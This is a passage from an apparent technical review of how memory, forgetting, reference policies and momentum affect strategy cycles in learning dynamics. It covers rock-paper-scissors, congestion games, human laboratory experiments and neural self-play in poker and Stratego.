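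The prediction is imperfect partly because the second-best reply may be almost as good as the best. A learner that chooses by softmax can then leave a best-reply cycle and reach an equilibrium. When Pangallo and colleagues set the payoff for every best reply to 1 and every other payoff to 0, the prediction became nearly perfect for all the learning rules except fictitious play, which often converges to mixed equilibria.

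Best-reply cycles are common in large games. Among random games with uncorrelated payoffs, one in eight has a cycle when each player has two moves, and 84% do when each has 30. Cycles are even more common in competitive games. With ten moves per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have none. But few random games resemble rock-paper-scissors, where a single cycle runs through every move. Pangallo and colleagues' counting formula finds such a cycle in only 1.6% of three-move games. In games with 20 moves, a common pattern is one pure equilibrium and one cycle of two moves per player, like the cycle in matching pennies.

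This study doesn't measure the effect of memory, because it ran experience-weighted attraction with summed scores and λ fixed at 0.18, a memory of five or six updates. The learners also chose sharply, with λ/β at 0.18 on Galla and Farmer's payoff scale, far below the threshold of 1.65. Pangallo and colleagues avoided settings in which learners play nearly evenly whatever the game, so their results show how much the game matters once learners respond strongly to it. This condition matters in rock-paper-scissors, where the predicted rate of failure to settle is 100%, but summed-score learners with β = 0.1 settle if their memory is short enough.

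The order of moves also matters in games with more than two players. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that players who best-reply in a fixed order reach a pure equilibrium in a vanishingly small fraction of large games. When the order is random, they reach one in almost all large games that have one. This difference doesn't arise with two players, because a player who moves twice in a row repeats the same move. Some of the cycles in many-player simulations may therefore come from the order in which players update.

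### Overshooting in a traffic game

*Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* analyses a game in which memory has the opposite effect on the equilibrium. Each day a large population of drivers chooses between two roads, and the cost of using a road is proportional to its traffic. At equilibrium a fraction b of the drivers uses the first road, and both roads cost the same. The drivers use summed scores. If x is the fraction on the first road today, tomorrow's fraction is

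x(new) = x^(1−λ) / [x^(1−λ) + (1 − x)^(1−λ) · exp(a(x − b))]

Here a is the intensity of choice multiplied by the total amount of traffic.

To find when the resting point is stable, let z = ln((1 − x)/x). The rule then becomes

z(new) = (1 − λ) · z + a(x − b)

Near the resting point x̄, a small deviation u in x changes z by −u/(x̄(1 − x̄)). Substituting this gives

u(new) = [1 − λ − a·x̄(1 − x̄)] · u

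The deviation dies out if the bracket is greater than −1, which means

a·x̄(1 − x̄) < 2 − λ

If the roads are identical, x̄ is ½ and the condition is a < 8 − 4λ. Stability therefore requires a to be below 8 if drivers never forget, and below 4 if they remember only the last day.

The instability here is an overshoot. When the first road is too crowded, so many drivers leave it that the second is too crowded the next day. Memory keeps a share 1 − λ of the old deviation. The correction points the opposite way, so this share offsets part of it and reduces the overshoot.

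In rock-paper-scissors, the response is at right angles to the deviation, so the preserved share of the old deviation can't offset the response and instead adds to the new deviation. This is why the same change in λ can stabilise one game and destabilise the other.

Averaging strengthens the effect of memory in the traffic game. Replacing a with λa gives a < 8/λ − 4 for identical roads, so the limit on a rises from 4 when memory covers only the last day to 76 when it covers ten days. Longer memory makes this equilibrium more stable under both scoring rules.

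Once the equilibrium is unstable, however, forgetting makes play more predictable. If a is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a cycle that repeats every two days, provided that

(1 − λ)/(2 − λ) < b < 1/(2 − λ)

When b is outside this range, play is chaotic. For b = 0.4, avoiding chaos at high a requires λ above 1/3, which means a memory of less than three days. With a memory of 100 days, the range is only 0.497 to 0.503, so almost any difference between the roads leads to chaos.

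In the two-day cycle at a = 35, b = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, about 99% of drivers take the first road one day and almost none take it the next. The average is about 50%, although the equilibrium is 40%. Drivers who never forget behave chaotically at a = 35, but their long-run average is exactly 40%. Here forgetting replaces chaos with a wide cycle and moves the time average away from equilibrium.

The cycle arises because all the drivers react to the same information at once. If they switched to the cheaper road one at a time, traffic would approach the equilibrium and stay there, so checking the game for best-reply cycles would not have predicted this behavior.

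### Cycles built into the game

The traffic cycle disappears if drivers respond less sharply, but some games produce a cycle through their structure alone. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) study such cycles using a game's preference graph. Each point of the graph is an outcome, meaning one move per player. An arrow leads from one outcome to another if a single player would gain by changing moves to get there.

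They proved that if a cycle in this graph has no arrows leading out of it, some range of starting strategies leads to it, whatever the size of the gains along the arrows. The result applies to the replicator equations and to best-response dynamics, the continuous version of fictitious play. The best-known example is the cycle Shapley found in 1964.

In rock-paper-scissors, the hand-played chase passes through the six outcomes in which someone wins. A losing player in the standard game can gain by switching to either the winning move or a tie, so arrows lead out of the cycle and the theorem doesn't apply. This is consistent with the replicator equations, whose loops in this game don't attract nearby trajectories. If a tie instead gave both players −1.5, a worse payoff than losing, a losing player would gain only by switching to the winning move. The cycle would then be stable because no arrow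 would leave the six outcomes.

When a cycle has arrows leading out, its stability depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Biggar and Papadimitriou test for stability by representing one lap as a matrix and checking its eigenvalues. The time to test a proposed cycle grows only polynomially with its size, though finding cycles to test may be harder. Biggar and Papadimitriou also proved that a cycle is stable under the replicator equations exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics, so in these two models, stability doesn't depend on whether learners choose smoothly or jump to the best reply.

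A cycle in the preferences can still fail to appear in play when learners forget quickly, an effect the replicator equations leave out. In the version where ties have a payoff of −1.5, the earlier continuous-time condition for unequal ties makes the centre stable if λ exceeds β/2. With summed scores and β = 0.1, learners who start near the centre will therefore settle there if their memory is shorter than 20 updates.

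### From random games to designed ones

Pangallo and colleagues treat random games as a baseline, as the ecologist Robert May did with random ecosystems in 1972. May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ones have lasted a long time, so ecologists asked what makes them different. Likewise, if a designed game cycles less than random games of the same size and competitiveness, something about its design must explain the difference.

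Galla and Farmer argue that any payoff table could have been drawn at random, so a game's competitiveness and the learners' parameters give a good estimate of whether play will settle. This works only if the game is typical of random games. Most large random games have best-reply cycles, but potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's incentives, have none, even though they could also be drawn at random.

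Random payoffs also lack similarities between moves, so knowing how one move performs in a random game doesn't help predict how the others will. In chess or poker, two strategies that differ in one rare situation earn almost the same against most opponents, and some strategies are bad against nearly everyone. The share of random games in which play cycles is therefore not the probability that play will cycle in a particular designed game.

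Among the random games, the zero-sum ones are the most relevant to self-play in two-player zero-sum games. In theory, any forgetting makes play settle in these games in continuous time, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The widespread chaos at long memory occurs mainly in games that are only partly competitive or have more than two players.

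## Laboratory experiments with people

The proofs and simulations assume a learning rule and work out its consequences. The softmax rule was first used to describe how people learn in games, so experiments with people can test it on learners whose rule the researcher didn't choose. People cycle in rock-paper-scissors, and the size of their cycles depends on the payoffs and on how fast they can adjust. Almost no experiments have tested the effect of reward memory.

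### Groups of eight on a heat map

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, ran 11 sessions with students in groups of eight. Each session had 25 paid periods of three minutes. Two earlier experiments, in which groups chose moves in separate rounds, had reported no cycles. The new software let players choose a mix of moves by clicking on a triangle, where a heat map showed what each mix would earn against the group's current average.

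The experiment used three payoff tables, all with an equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. In the stable game, a win earned 30 or 60 points more than a tie, and a loss earned 6 or 12 points less. In the two unstable games, a win earned only 6 or 12 points more than a tie, and a loss earned 30 or 60 points less. Smooth best-response learning should lead to equilibrium in the stable game and to a lasting cycle in the unstable games. One unstable game reversed which moves beat which, so its cycle should run in the opposite direction to the other's.

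Players adjusted in one of four ways. In the slow continuous mode, a player's mix of moves shifted gradually towards the point they clicked, taking ten seconds to cross from one corner to another. In the instant continuous mode, it jumped there. The two discrete modes divided each period into 20 rounds of nine seconds. Players could choose any mix in one of these modes and only a single move in the other.

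Cason and colleagues measured cycling by drawing a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counting how often the group's average crossed it in each direction. Their cycle index is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum. It is 1 or −1 if every crossing goes the same way and near 0 if there is no consistent direction. They measured width by summing the squared deviations of the three probabilities from equilibrium. The table gives both measures from He's (2014) slides on the experiment, which have the same title as the paper. The unstable game has the usual order of moves.

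| Adjustment | Cycle index: stable game | Cycle index: unstable game | Squared distance: stable game | Squared distance: unstable game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow continuous | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Instant continuous | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.039 | 0.112 |
| Discrete, any mix | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Discrete, single moves | −0.04 | 0.68 | 0.093 | 0.129 |

In every mode, cycles were wider in the unstable game, as the theory predicts, but always narrower than the Shapley triangle, whose squared distance is 0.187. Groups played the reversed game only in slow mode, where its index was −0.94. The players saw neutral labels for the moves, so the reversal is good evidence that the payoffs drove the cycle.

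In the stable game, cycles usually shrank over the five periods that a group spent on it. But in the continuous modes they levelled off at a distance of about 0.1 from equilibrium, which was surprising because they should have died out.

Chance accounts for much of the distance in the bottom row. If eight people each independently drew one move from the equilibrium mix, the expected squared distance would be 0.078. That is most of the 0.093 in the stable game, where the index also shows no rotation.

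### Step size as an explanation

Cason and colleagues suggest that people kept cycling in the stable game because they adjusted too much at a time. In their model, some players move part of the way towards a softmax reply to the group's current mix. The step size, s, is the fraction of players who move multiplied by the fraction of the way they move. The group's mix then follows the earlier update for constant forgetting, with s replacing λ and a softmax reply replacing the best response.

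In continuous time, the stable game's equilibrium attracts the group at any intensity of choice β, but in discrete time it does so only if s is below a limit. That limit is about 0.3 at β = 0.2 and, by the same linear calculation, about 0.1 at β = 0.5. Above the limit, the group keeps overshooting the equilibrium, but its cycles remain narrower than in the unstable game.

Cason and colleagues expected the effective step to be smallest in the slow mode, followed by instant, discrete with mixes and discrete with single moves. The distances in the stable game follow this order, but in the unstable game the instant mode had wider cycles than the discrete mode with mixes. Step size is a plausible explanation, but they worked it out after collecting the data, and chance inflates the distance most in the mode where they expected the largest steps.

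A small s means that old choices persist in the group's current mix, like a long passive memory in Burridge's model. The slow mode therefore comes closest to a test of such memory, and it produced the narrowest cycles in both games. Its cycles were also slower. In the stable game, a cycle took about 21 seconds in slow mode and 10 in instant mode, as estimated from the net number of crossings.

But the software imposed this persistence, and the players didn't remember more than before. Cason and colleagues point out that long memory can also make steps small, as in fictitious play, but they consider this less relevant to their experiment because players could see the current state of the group. In the continuous modes, a player who had forgotten every earlier payoff could still find the best reply on the heat map.

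### Cycles in separate rounds

Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles when groups played the stable game in discrete rounds. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, found two errors in how the original program counted line crossings. It sometimes misjudged whether a path had crossed the line, and it ignored steps that began or ended exactly on it. Correcting the errors raised the two indices from 0.30 and −0.04 to 0.38 and 0.13, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

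The comment then moved the centre of the count away from equilibrium. The indices became 0.41 and 0.14, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.028, both below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. This is weak evidence, because the new centres came from a scan of the whole triangle, and trying many centres makes a low p-value easier to find. The comment describes the chosen centres as close to average play, but for single moves, the new centre (22% rock, 40% paper) is no closer to the observed average (25% rock, 32% paper) than the equilibrium is. An index of 0.14 also means only 4.1 crossings one way for every 3.3 the other way.

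A larger experiment, which shares two authors with the comment, gives better evidence of cycles in discrete rounds. Wang and colleagues had 60 groups of six students play 300 rounds each. In every round, a computer paired the players at random and showed them their own payoff and their opponent's move. A loss paid 0, a tie 1 and a win between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. A winning payoff of 2 gives the standard game in different units. Theory predicts that the equilibrium is unstable when a win pays less than 2 and stable when it pays more.

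Wang and colleagues excluded one group that hardly changed its moves. Of the other 59 groups, 48 cycled in the expected direction, from rock to paper to scissors. The average frequency ranged from 0.031 laps per round with the smallest winning payoff to 0.018 with the largest, or one lap every 32 to 56 rounds. The differences in frequency between payoffs were not statistically significant. Cycling was slightly faster in the second half of the session, so it wasn't fading within 300 rounds. These frequencies don't measure the width of the cycles, so they can't show whether the cycles grew.

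### A cycle from one round of memory

Wang and colleagues explain the cycle by how players responded to a win, a tie or a loss. Winners tended to repeat their move. When a win paid 2 or more, losers were most likely to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent, for instance from rock to scissors after losing to paper. The crude learner in the hand-played chase would respond in both of these ways, though people only tended to do so.

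Their model specifies how likely players are to repeat their move or switch in either direction after each result. It has no reward score, and each player uses all three moves equally often in the long run. The group still cycles if players are more likely to repeat a move after a win than after a loss, even if those who switch choose either direction equally often. With probabilities measured from the experiment, the model predicts average cycling frequencies between 0.017 and 0.035, close to the observed ones. A simpler model, in which players respond only to their own last move, predicts almost no cycling.

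One round of memory is therefore enough to produce cycles like those in the experiment, but people may remember more than one round. The response probabilities come from the same games as the cycles they explain, and a softmax learner with a longer memory would show similar tendencies, because a win raises the score of the winning move. Wang and colleagues leave open the effect of memory length.

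The cycles may also persist because of sampling noise, as in Galla's model. This noise is large in a group of six people, so repeating the experiment with larger groups would help test this explanation.

### Memory values fitted to human play

Unlike the conditional-response model, experience-weighted attraction includes reward scores, so researchers can use it to estimate a memory-loss rate from people's choices. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, fitted the model to three sets of experimental data. Players typically kept 80% to 100% of their old scores from one round to the next, which corresponds to a λ of at most 0.2 and a memory of at least five rounds. The estimates of how new payoffs enter the score ranged all the way from summing to averaging.

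Galla and Farmer summarise a later set of fits that vary just as widely between games. κ ranges from 0.15, close to averaging, to 0.99, close to summing. The weight of payoffs not received, δ, ranges from 0 to 0.94. Pooling the data gives a ratio λ/β of about 0.03, again with considerable variation. From this, they suggest that people learning games that are not zero-sum may be in or near the chaotic range. They caution that the experiments used games with few moves, while their theory is about games with many.

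Uncertainty about κ matters as much as uncertainty about memory. With λ = 0.1 and β = 3.3, which match the pooled ratio, the earlier stability condition implies that the equilibrium of standard rock-paper-scissors is stable only if κ is below about 0.14. A learner who averages payoffs would therefore spiral inwards, while one with the same λ and β but any κ in the fitted range would spiral outwards. These numbers are only illustrative, because β depends on the experiment's payoff units and the condition assumes δ = 1.

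A single value of λ for each game also hides differences between people. Cheung and Friedman, in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, found that some players behaved as if they weighted all past rounds equally, others responded only to the latest round, and some fell in between. Models that treated all players as identical fitted significantly less well and sometimes led to wrong conclusions. Burridge's simulations suggest that these differences matter for cycles, because the number of long-memory players in a mixed group can determine whether a cycle appears.

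### Showing and hiding the past

Some experiments varied what players knew about earlier rounds, but not in rock-paper-scissors. Friedman (1996), in *Equilibrium in Evolutionary Games*, reports 26 sessions with groups of 6 to 24 people. Bouchez and Friedman (2000), in *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games*, describe the design in more detail and summarise more than 300 runs, most of them with two-move games. In some runs, players saw on screen how the whole opposing population had played in each earlier period. In others, they knew only their own past moves and payoffs, which they could write down.

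In Bouchez and Friedman's experiments, play settled faster when the screen showed the history, and they report that this held for their two-population games generally. If the display in effect lengthened people's memories, this result is some evidence against the idea that longer memory amplifies cycles. The most relevant game is between buyers and sellers. Its only equilibrium is mixed, so best replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies. Bouchez and Friedman plot four runs of this game, all without the history display. One seemed to spiral outwards, one made two loops around the equilibrium, one drifted weakly and one may have been spiralling inwards.

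However, the display changed more than memory. When players met random opponents, it also showed them what the rest of the population had just done, which reduced the sampling noise in their estimates. The runs also lasted only 10 to 16 periods, less than half a cycle at the speed Wang and colleagues observed in rock-paper-scissors.

Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) come closer to manipulating the reward score itself, and one of their games resembles rock-paper-scissors. In their low-information treatments, players saw either the average payoff each of their actions had earned so far or the payoff they would have earned by always choosing differently. Both displays cover the past, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of δ rather than memory length.

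The human rock-paper-scissors experiments described here varied the payoffs and the speed of adjustment, but none varied reward memory. Experimenters could come close with a simple change to the heat-map experiment, colouring the map by what each mix would earn against the group's average past play instead of its current play. They could then average over the last 5, 20 or 60 seconds while keeping the speed of adjustment fixed. By Burridge's analysis, the longer windows should produce stronger cycles.

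## Neural-network experiments on averaging and reference policies

Poker and Stratego have far more situations than a table of scores can cover, so agents that play them use a neural network instead. Strategy cycles can still occur, depending partly on how the agent stores its past, but researchers have mostly tested records of past behaviour and old policies rather than the decay of past rewards.

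### What a network changes

A table stores a separate score for every move in every situation, so updating one score doesn't change the others. A network computes all its choices from shared parameters, so an update based on one situation also changes its behaviour in others. Networks also usually learn from samples of play, which adds noise like that which kept Galla's learners cycling. And an agent that assigns too much probability to one move stops trying the others, so it learns nothing new about them.

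Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, comes close to isolating the effect of shared parameters. Leal removed sampling noise by calculating the exact probabilities that each update should produce, then fitted either a table or a 770-parameter network to them. The game was Kuhn poker, a three-card game with a range of equilibria that differ in how often the first player bluffs with a jack. Leal steered training towards nine different bluffing rates, with 30 runs for each type of policy. At every target, the average rates for the table and the network agreed to within 0.03. The comparison uses the least exploitable policy saved in each run, so it shows where training leads but not whether the last iterate stays there.

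With sampled play, whether agents converge depends on the size of the game. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning in the Generalized Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, Mali and Czibula trained agents by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that adjusts the network directly to make successful actions more likely and limits the size of each adjustment. Two agents with three moves converged to equilibrium when each saw only the other's last move. Three agents with three moves came close to it, after some early swings and with a lower learning rate. With more than three agents, or with two agents and more than five moves, average rewards rose and fell indefinitely.

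Longer histories of observed moves also seemed to widen the swings. These histories are memory in the strategy, as in the work of Fujimoto and colleagues, rather than reward memory. Longer histories also make learning harder, even when the opponent's strategy is fixed and no cycle is possible. Against opponents that played a fixed, uneven mix of moves, a PPO agent earned 98% of the available reward when it saw up to three past moves, but about 87% when it saw fifteen. Some of the wider swings may therefore come from poorer learning.

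### Storing past behaviour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) adapts fictitious play to neural networks. In its method, neural fictitious self-play, each agent trains two networks. One uses Q-learning to find a best response to opponents' past play. The other imitates the agent's past best responses, so it approximates their average. During training, the agent plays the average strategy 90% of the time and the best response 10%.

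Each network learns from its own memory:

- The best-response network has a buffer of the latest 200,000 transitions, each of which records a move, its reward and the situation that followed.
- The averaging network has a store of 2 million of the agent's own best-response moves. Reservoir sampling gives every past move the same chance of being in it, so after 20 million moves, each has a 10% chance of still being there.

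The second memory, a reservoir, weights past behaviour equally, as fictitious play does. In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two betting rounds, exploitability fell to 0.06. Heinrich and Silver then changed one component at a time. Training diverged when they replaced the reservoir with a sliding window, which showed the averaging network only recent behaviour. A reservoir that gradually favoured recent moves gave noisy results. Progress stalled when agents played the best response half the time instead of 10%.

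Limited memory alone doesn't explain the divergence. Heinrich and Silver also ran an exact version without networks, in which the newest best response always had the same weight in the average. Its exploitability seemed to level off instead of diverging, and smaller weights slowed early progress but gave a better final result. This agrees with the theory of constant forgetting in rock-paper-scissors, where longer memory narrows the cycle. The sliding window also drops old moves abruptly and gives the network less varied data, and either could have made training less stable.

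A large game does not require equal weighting of the whole past either. For limit Texas hold'em, Heinrich and Silver used a store of 30 million moves, in which each new move had at least a 25% chance of replacing a random old one. A move therefore stayed in the store for at most about 120 million new moves on average. The resulting agent lost only narrowly to the three best programs from a 2014 competition.

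Equal weighting also converges slowly. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran exact fictitious play on four board games with hidden moves. In three of them, fictitious play's exploitability after 512 iterations was between 0.10 and 0.29, while discounted CFR had reached about 0.001 or less. In the fourth, where the first player has a strategy that always wins, both methods reached nearly zero. Karthikeyan and Pant use the same equal weighting in games with continuous movement, such as racing. Their agents outperform standard reinforcement learning but also represent policies differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

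### The age of stored rewards

The memory of past behaviour resembles Burridge's passive memory, because lengthening it makes the average strategy change more slowly. The transition buffer is closer to reward memory. It contains rewards earned against earlier versions of the opponents, so it works like an observation window.

Heinrich and Silver varied this buffer in a control experiment with deep Q-networks, which train a neural network by Q-learning and nearly always choose the action with the highest estimated value. They tried a reservoir and a sliding window, each holding up to 2 million transitions, with three learning rates and two levels of exploration. The best of the twelve combinations used the sliding window, but its current strategy was highly exploitable and its average strategy didn't approach equilibrium.

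Neither type of buffer was enough to make these agents converge. Heinrich and Silver report only the best combination, so their results don't show the effect of the buffer's age. They attribute the failure to agents nearly always playing the move they currently rate highest, which generates experience from a narrow and rapidly changing set of situations.

Burridge's analysis suggests another reason why neural fictitious self-play can tolerate old rewards. A long window does less harm when agents change slowly, and the average strategy changes by smaller steps as training goes on, so a buffer of fixed length covers less and less change. Testing this would require varying the buffer's length while keeping how fast the average strategy changes fixed. Rudolph and colleagues varied the sizes of both memories, but changed many other settings at the same time.

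### A fixed reference acts like forgetting

Another way to stop a cycle is to pull each new policy towards a reference policy. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, uses a fixed reference ρ. At each update, the learner chooses the mix x that maximises

expected payoff − T · KL(x, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(x, x(old))

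KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, T is the strength of the pull towards the reference, and η is the step size. If the reference plays every move equally often, the pull favours random play. Many policy-gradient methods do something similar with an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable play.

Solving for the best mix shows what this has to do with memory:

ln xᵢ(new) = (1 − λ) · ln xᵢ(old) + λ · ln ρᵢ + β · payoff of move i + a constant

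λ = Tη / (1 + Tη) and β = η / (1 + Tη)

With a uniform reference, this is exactly the softmax rule with summed scores. A stronger pull means a larger λ and so a shorter reward memory. With η = 0.1, the memory spans about 1,000 updates at T = 0.01 and about 200 at T = 0.05, while β is almost the same for both. At that β, the longest stable memory in rock-paper-scissors is about 600 updates, so the learner with T = 0.01 spirals outwards and the one with T = 0.05 spirals inwards.

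The ratio λ/β equals T, so T is also the temperature of the equivalent learner with averaged scores. Like smoothed Q-learning, magnetic mirror descent converges to a regularised equilibrium, which differs somewhat from the Nash equilibrium in most games.

### Plain policy gradients with more randomness

Researchers had long assumed that ordinary policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information because self-play cycles. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that poor settings caused the failures. They compared seven algorithms on five games, including a version of tic-tac-toe where players can't see each other's marks. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, the situations that a player can tell apart. They measured exploitability exactly over 7,000 training runs.

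PPO, phasic policy gradient (a related method) and magnetic mirror descent performed about equally well. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics, which uses a moving reference, matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. Entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results. Seven popular software libraries default to values between 0 and 0.01.

By the formula above, raising T from 0.01 to between 0.05 and 0.2 makes λ about 5 to 20 times larger for the same small step size, with little change in β. The results therefore hint that agents with a shorter summed-reward memory did better. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to varying reward memory in a deep agent, but none varies it alone. Rudolph and colleagues changed many settings at random in each run, and more entropy also makes agents explore more and shifts the point where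 they settle. The formula is exact for a table with known payoffs but only an analogy for a network trained by PPO.

The scores also don't show whether a cycle disappeared, because exploitability can fall for other reasons. The agents were still far from equilibrium after 10 million steps. Magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in one game and 0.20 in another, on a scale where 1 means the best opponent always wins. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are similar, and that other settings or longer training could change the ranking.

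### A reference that resets

A fixed reference leaves the learner short of the Nash equilibrium unless the reference happens to be one. Regularised Nash dynamics deals with this by moving the reference. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that they penalise departures from the reference.
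2. Train until the policy settles.
3. Make that policy the new reference and repeat.

At the end of each phase, the policy satisfies

ln xᵢ = ln ρᵢ + (payoff of move i) / T + a constant

Perolat and colleagues give an example in matching pennies with T = 0.2, where both players start with a reference that chooses heads 99.9% of the time. The first phase ends with heads at 89.6% for one player and 26.3% for the other. Continuing with the formula gives 47% and 39% after the second phase and 48% and 50% after the third.

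Under this formula, old payoffs fade within a phase, but the learner sums rewards across phases without forgetting. This is because each phase adds its final payoffs to the log-probabilities of its reference policy, and the next phase starts from that total. Ordinary softmax learners spiral outwards when they sum rewards in this way.

Regularised Nash dynamics converges because each phase adds the payoffs from its end, after the opponent has adjusted. Optimistic updates approximate this by forecasting the next payoff. In rock-paper-scissors with T = 0.2, each phase shrinks a small deviation from equilibrium to about a third of its size, whereas adding the payoffs from the start of the phase would triple it. Unlimited reward memory therefore doesn't have to amplify a cycle if each phase lasts long enough for play to settle.

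The formula also helps explain one of Leal's results. In games with many equilibria, starting the reference at a chosen equilibrium usually led training back to it, with an average error of 0.007 across five games. The first reference stays in the running total, so it continues to influence the outcome. Convergence depended on step size. With large steps, exploitability ended between 0.18 and 0.33 in two of the games. With steps a quarter of the size and longer training, it fell below 0.001 in both.

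DeepNash, the Stratego program of Perolat and colleagues, applies the method to a deep network. In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces whose types the opponent can't see. DeepNash used T = 0.2 and held each reference for 10,000 learning steps early in training and up to 100,000 later. It gradually introduced each new reference over the first half of a phase. The references were running averages of recent networks, with each new network contributing 0.1%.

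DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games against strong human players and reached third place on a large online platform. This shows that self-play with a moving reference can produce a strong final policy in a very large game. Win rates don't measure how exploitable that policy is, and Stratego is too large to compute a best response. The win rates also don't show how much the moving reference contributed compared with the network or the rest of the training.

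### References that fall too far behind

Savcı compared ways of updating the reference policy. The study's own method, GARIP, uses a running average of the agent's past policies as the reference. The first tests used tables instead of networks and measured the last iterate after 5,000 steps. Exploitability here is summed over both players and is at most 2 in rock-paper-scissors.

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors | Random game with ten moves per player |
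|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient self-play | 1.999 | 2.522 |
| Fixed uniform reference | 0.0000 | 0.1207 |
| Periodically reset reference | 0.0012 | 0.0944 |
| Running average (GARIP) | 0.0003 | 0.0028 |

The fixed reference's perfect score in rock-paper-scissors means little, because a uniform reference is already the equilibrium. The random game is more informative, although Savcı notes that the periodically reset reference does as well as GARIP once its settings are tuned.

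Savcı then trained networks with PPO on a zero-sum version of the Coin Game, in which two agents compete to collect coins. After training, Savcı froze the agent and trained a new opponent to exploit it. A run counted as a collapse if the opponent earned a positive return. At a mean lag of 100 steps, none of the 40 runs using a running average collapsed, but 10 of the 40 runs using a reference that reset every 200 steps did.

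The mean lags matched, but the peak lag of the periodically reset reference was twice as long. At equal peak lags, the difference mostly disappears:

| Peak lag in steps | Collapses with running average | Collapses with periodic reset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 25% | 25% |
| 400 | 50% | 47% |
| 800 | 75% | 55% |

Savcı's explanation is that the pull towards an old policy grows with both the strength setting and the reference's lag. When the pull outweighs what the agent is learning from the game, it drags the agent back to an outdated policy that opponents can exploit. Each row combines ten runs at each of four strengths (0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2). The running-average column is exactly what we would see if every run collapsed when strength times lag was 400 or more, and none did when it was 200 or less. If so, runs at the same setting nearly always had the same outcome, and each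 row's 40 runs provide less evidence than 40 independent results would.

So a reference policy can preserve too much of the past, as an observation window can. But Savcı measured exploitability, not the width or speed of a cycle, so a collapse doesn't show that a cycle grew. Extrapolating the running average forward to offset its lag also reduced collapses from 12 of 18 runs to none when the average was slow, taking in 0.25% of the current policy per step. With a faster average of 5% per step, collapses rose from none to 2 of 18 because the reference overshot.

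### When a reference helps

Savcı also trained agents on four board games. The table shows how often a newly trained opponent beat the frozen agent, so lower numbers are better.

| Game | Plain self-play | Fixed reference | Periodic reset | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex | 93% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

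Savcı concludes that a moving reference helps only in games where plain self-play cycles through strategies. In Animal Shogi, a small chess-like game, plain self-play improved steadily. The new opponent's win rate fell from 52% after 250 updates to 28% after 1,000, and the plain agent also beat both agents with moving references head to head. In Connect Four, the win rate fell only from 90% to 82%, and Savcı attributes the small drop to cycling.

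A flat curve can also mean that an agent is learning slowly. Savcı gives this explanation for Hex, where the win rate stayed at 93% and no method worked well. The evidence for cycling in Connect Four and Othello is therefore indirect. Plain self-play clearly improved only in Animal Shogi. All these results come from one author, with eight to ten runs per setting.

### Momentum

An optimiser with momentum carries part of each change to a network's parameters over into the next. With a typical setting of 0.9, each change is 0.9 times the previous change plus 0.1 times the change computed from the latest data, so it reflects roughly the last ten updates. In self-play those updates depend on rewards, so momentum acts as a short reward memory and delays the learner's response.

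Adding momentum m to Galla's linearised rule for summed scores multiplies the stability threshold for λ by

(1 + m) / (1 − m)

For m = 0.9, the factor is 19, so with β = 0.1, the longest memory at which the centre of rock-paper-scissors is stable falls from about 600 updates to about 32. This form of momentum does not change the response to a lasting advantage, so the delay alone destabilises the learners.

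Negative momentum partly reverses the previous change at each update. With m = −0.5, the factor is one third, which allows a memory of about 1,800 updates. The factor stays above zero for every m above −1, so learners that never forget still spiral outwards if they update at the same time. The same calculation predicts that they spiral inwards if they take turns and use small steps.

Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, found the same pattern. They proved that alternating updates are more stable than simultaneous ones in simple games, and that adding negative momentum makes alternating updates converge on a difficult toy problem. Negative momentum also worked on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. These networks compete but have different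 tasks, so the experiment isn't self-play in the usual sense.

*On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization* (2020) studies games in which each player's own objective already damps the cycle. Near the solution, the number of steps grows in proportion to κ^1.5 with negative momentum and κ² without it, where κ measures how unevenly curved the problem is. Negative momentum is still slower than the best possible rate.

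Heinrich and Silver trained their poker agents without momentum, and Perolat and colleagues set DeepNash's momentum to zero. Both choices fit the calculation for rock-paper-scissors, but they were design decisions, not controlled tests of momentum.

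## Experiments with populations and past opponents

An agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat earlier ones. Developers of large systems therefore often store old versions and keep training the agent against them. These opponent pools usually make agents harder to beat. But a pool differs from a reward memory, and it can make a cycle grow in a purely cyclic game.

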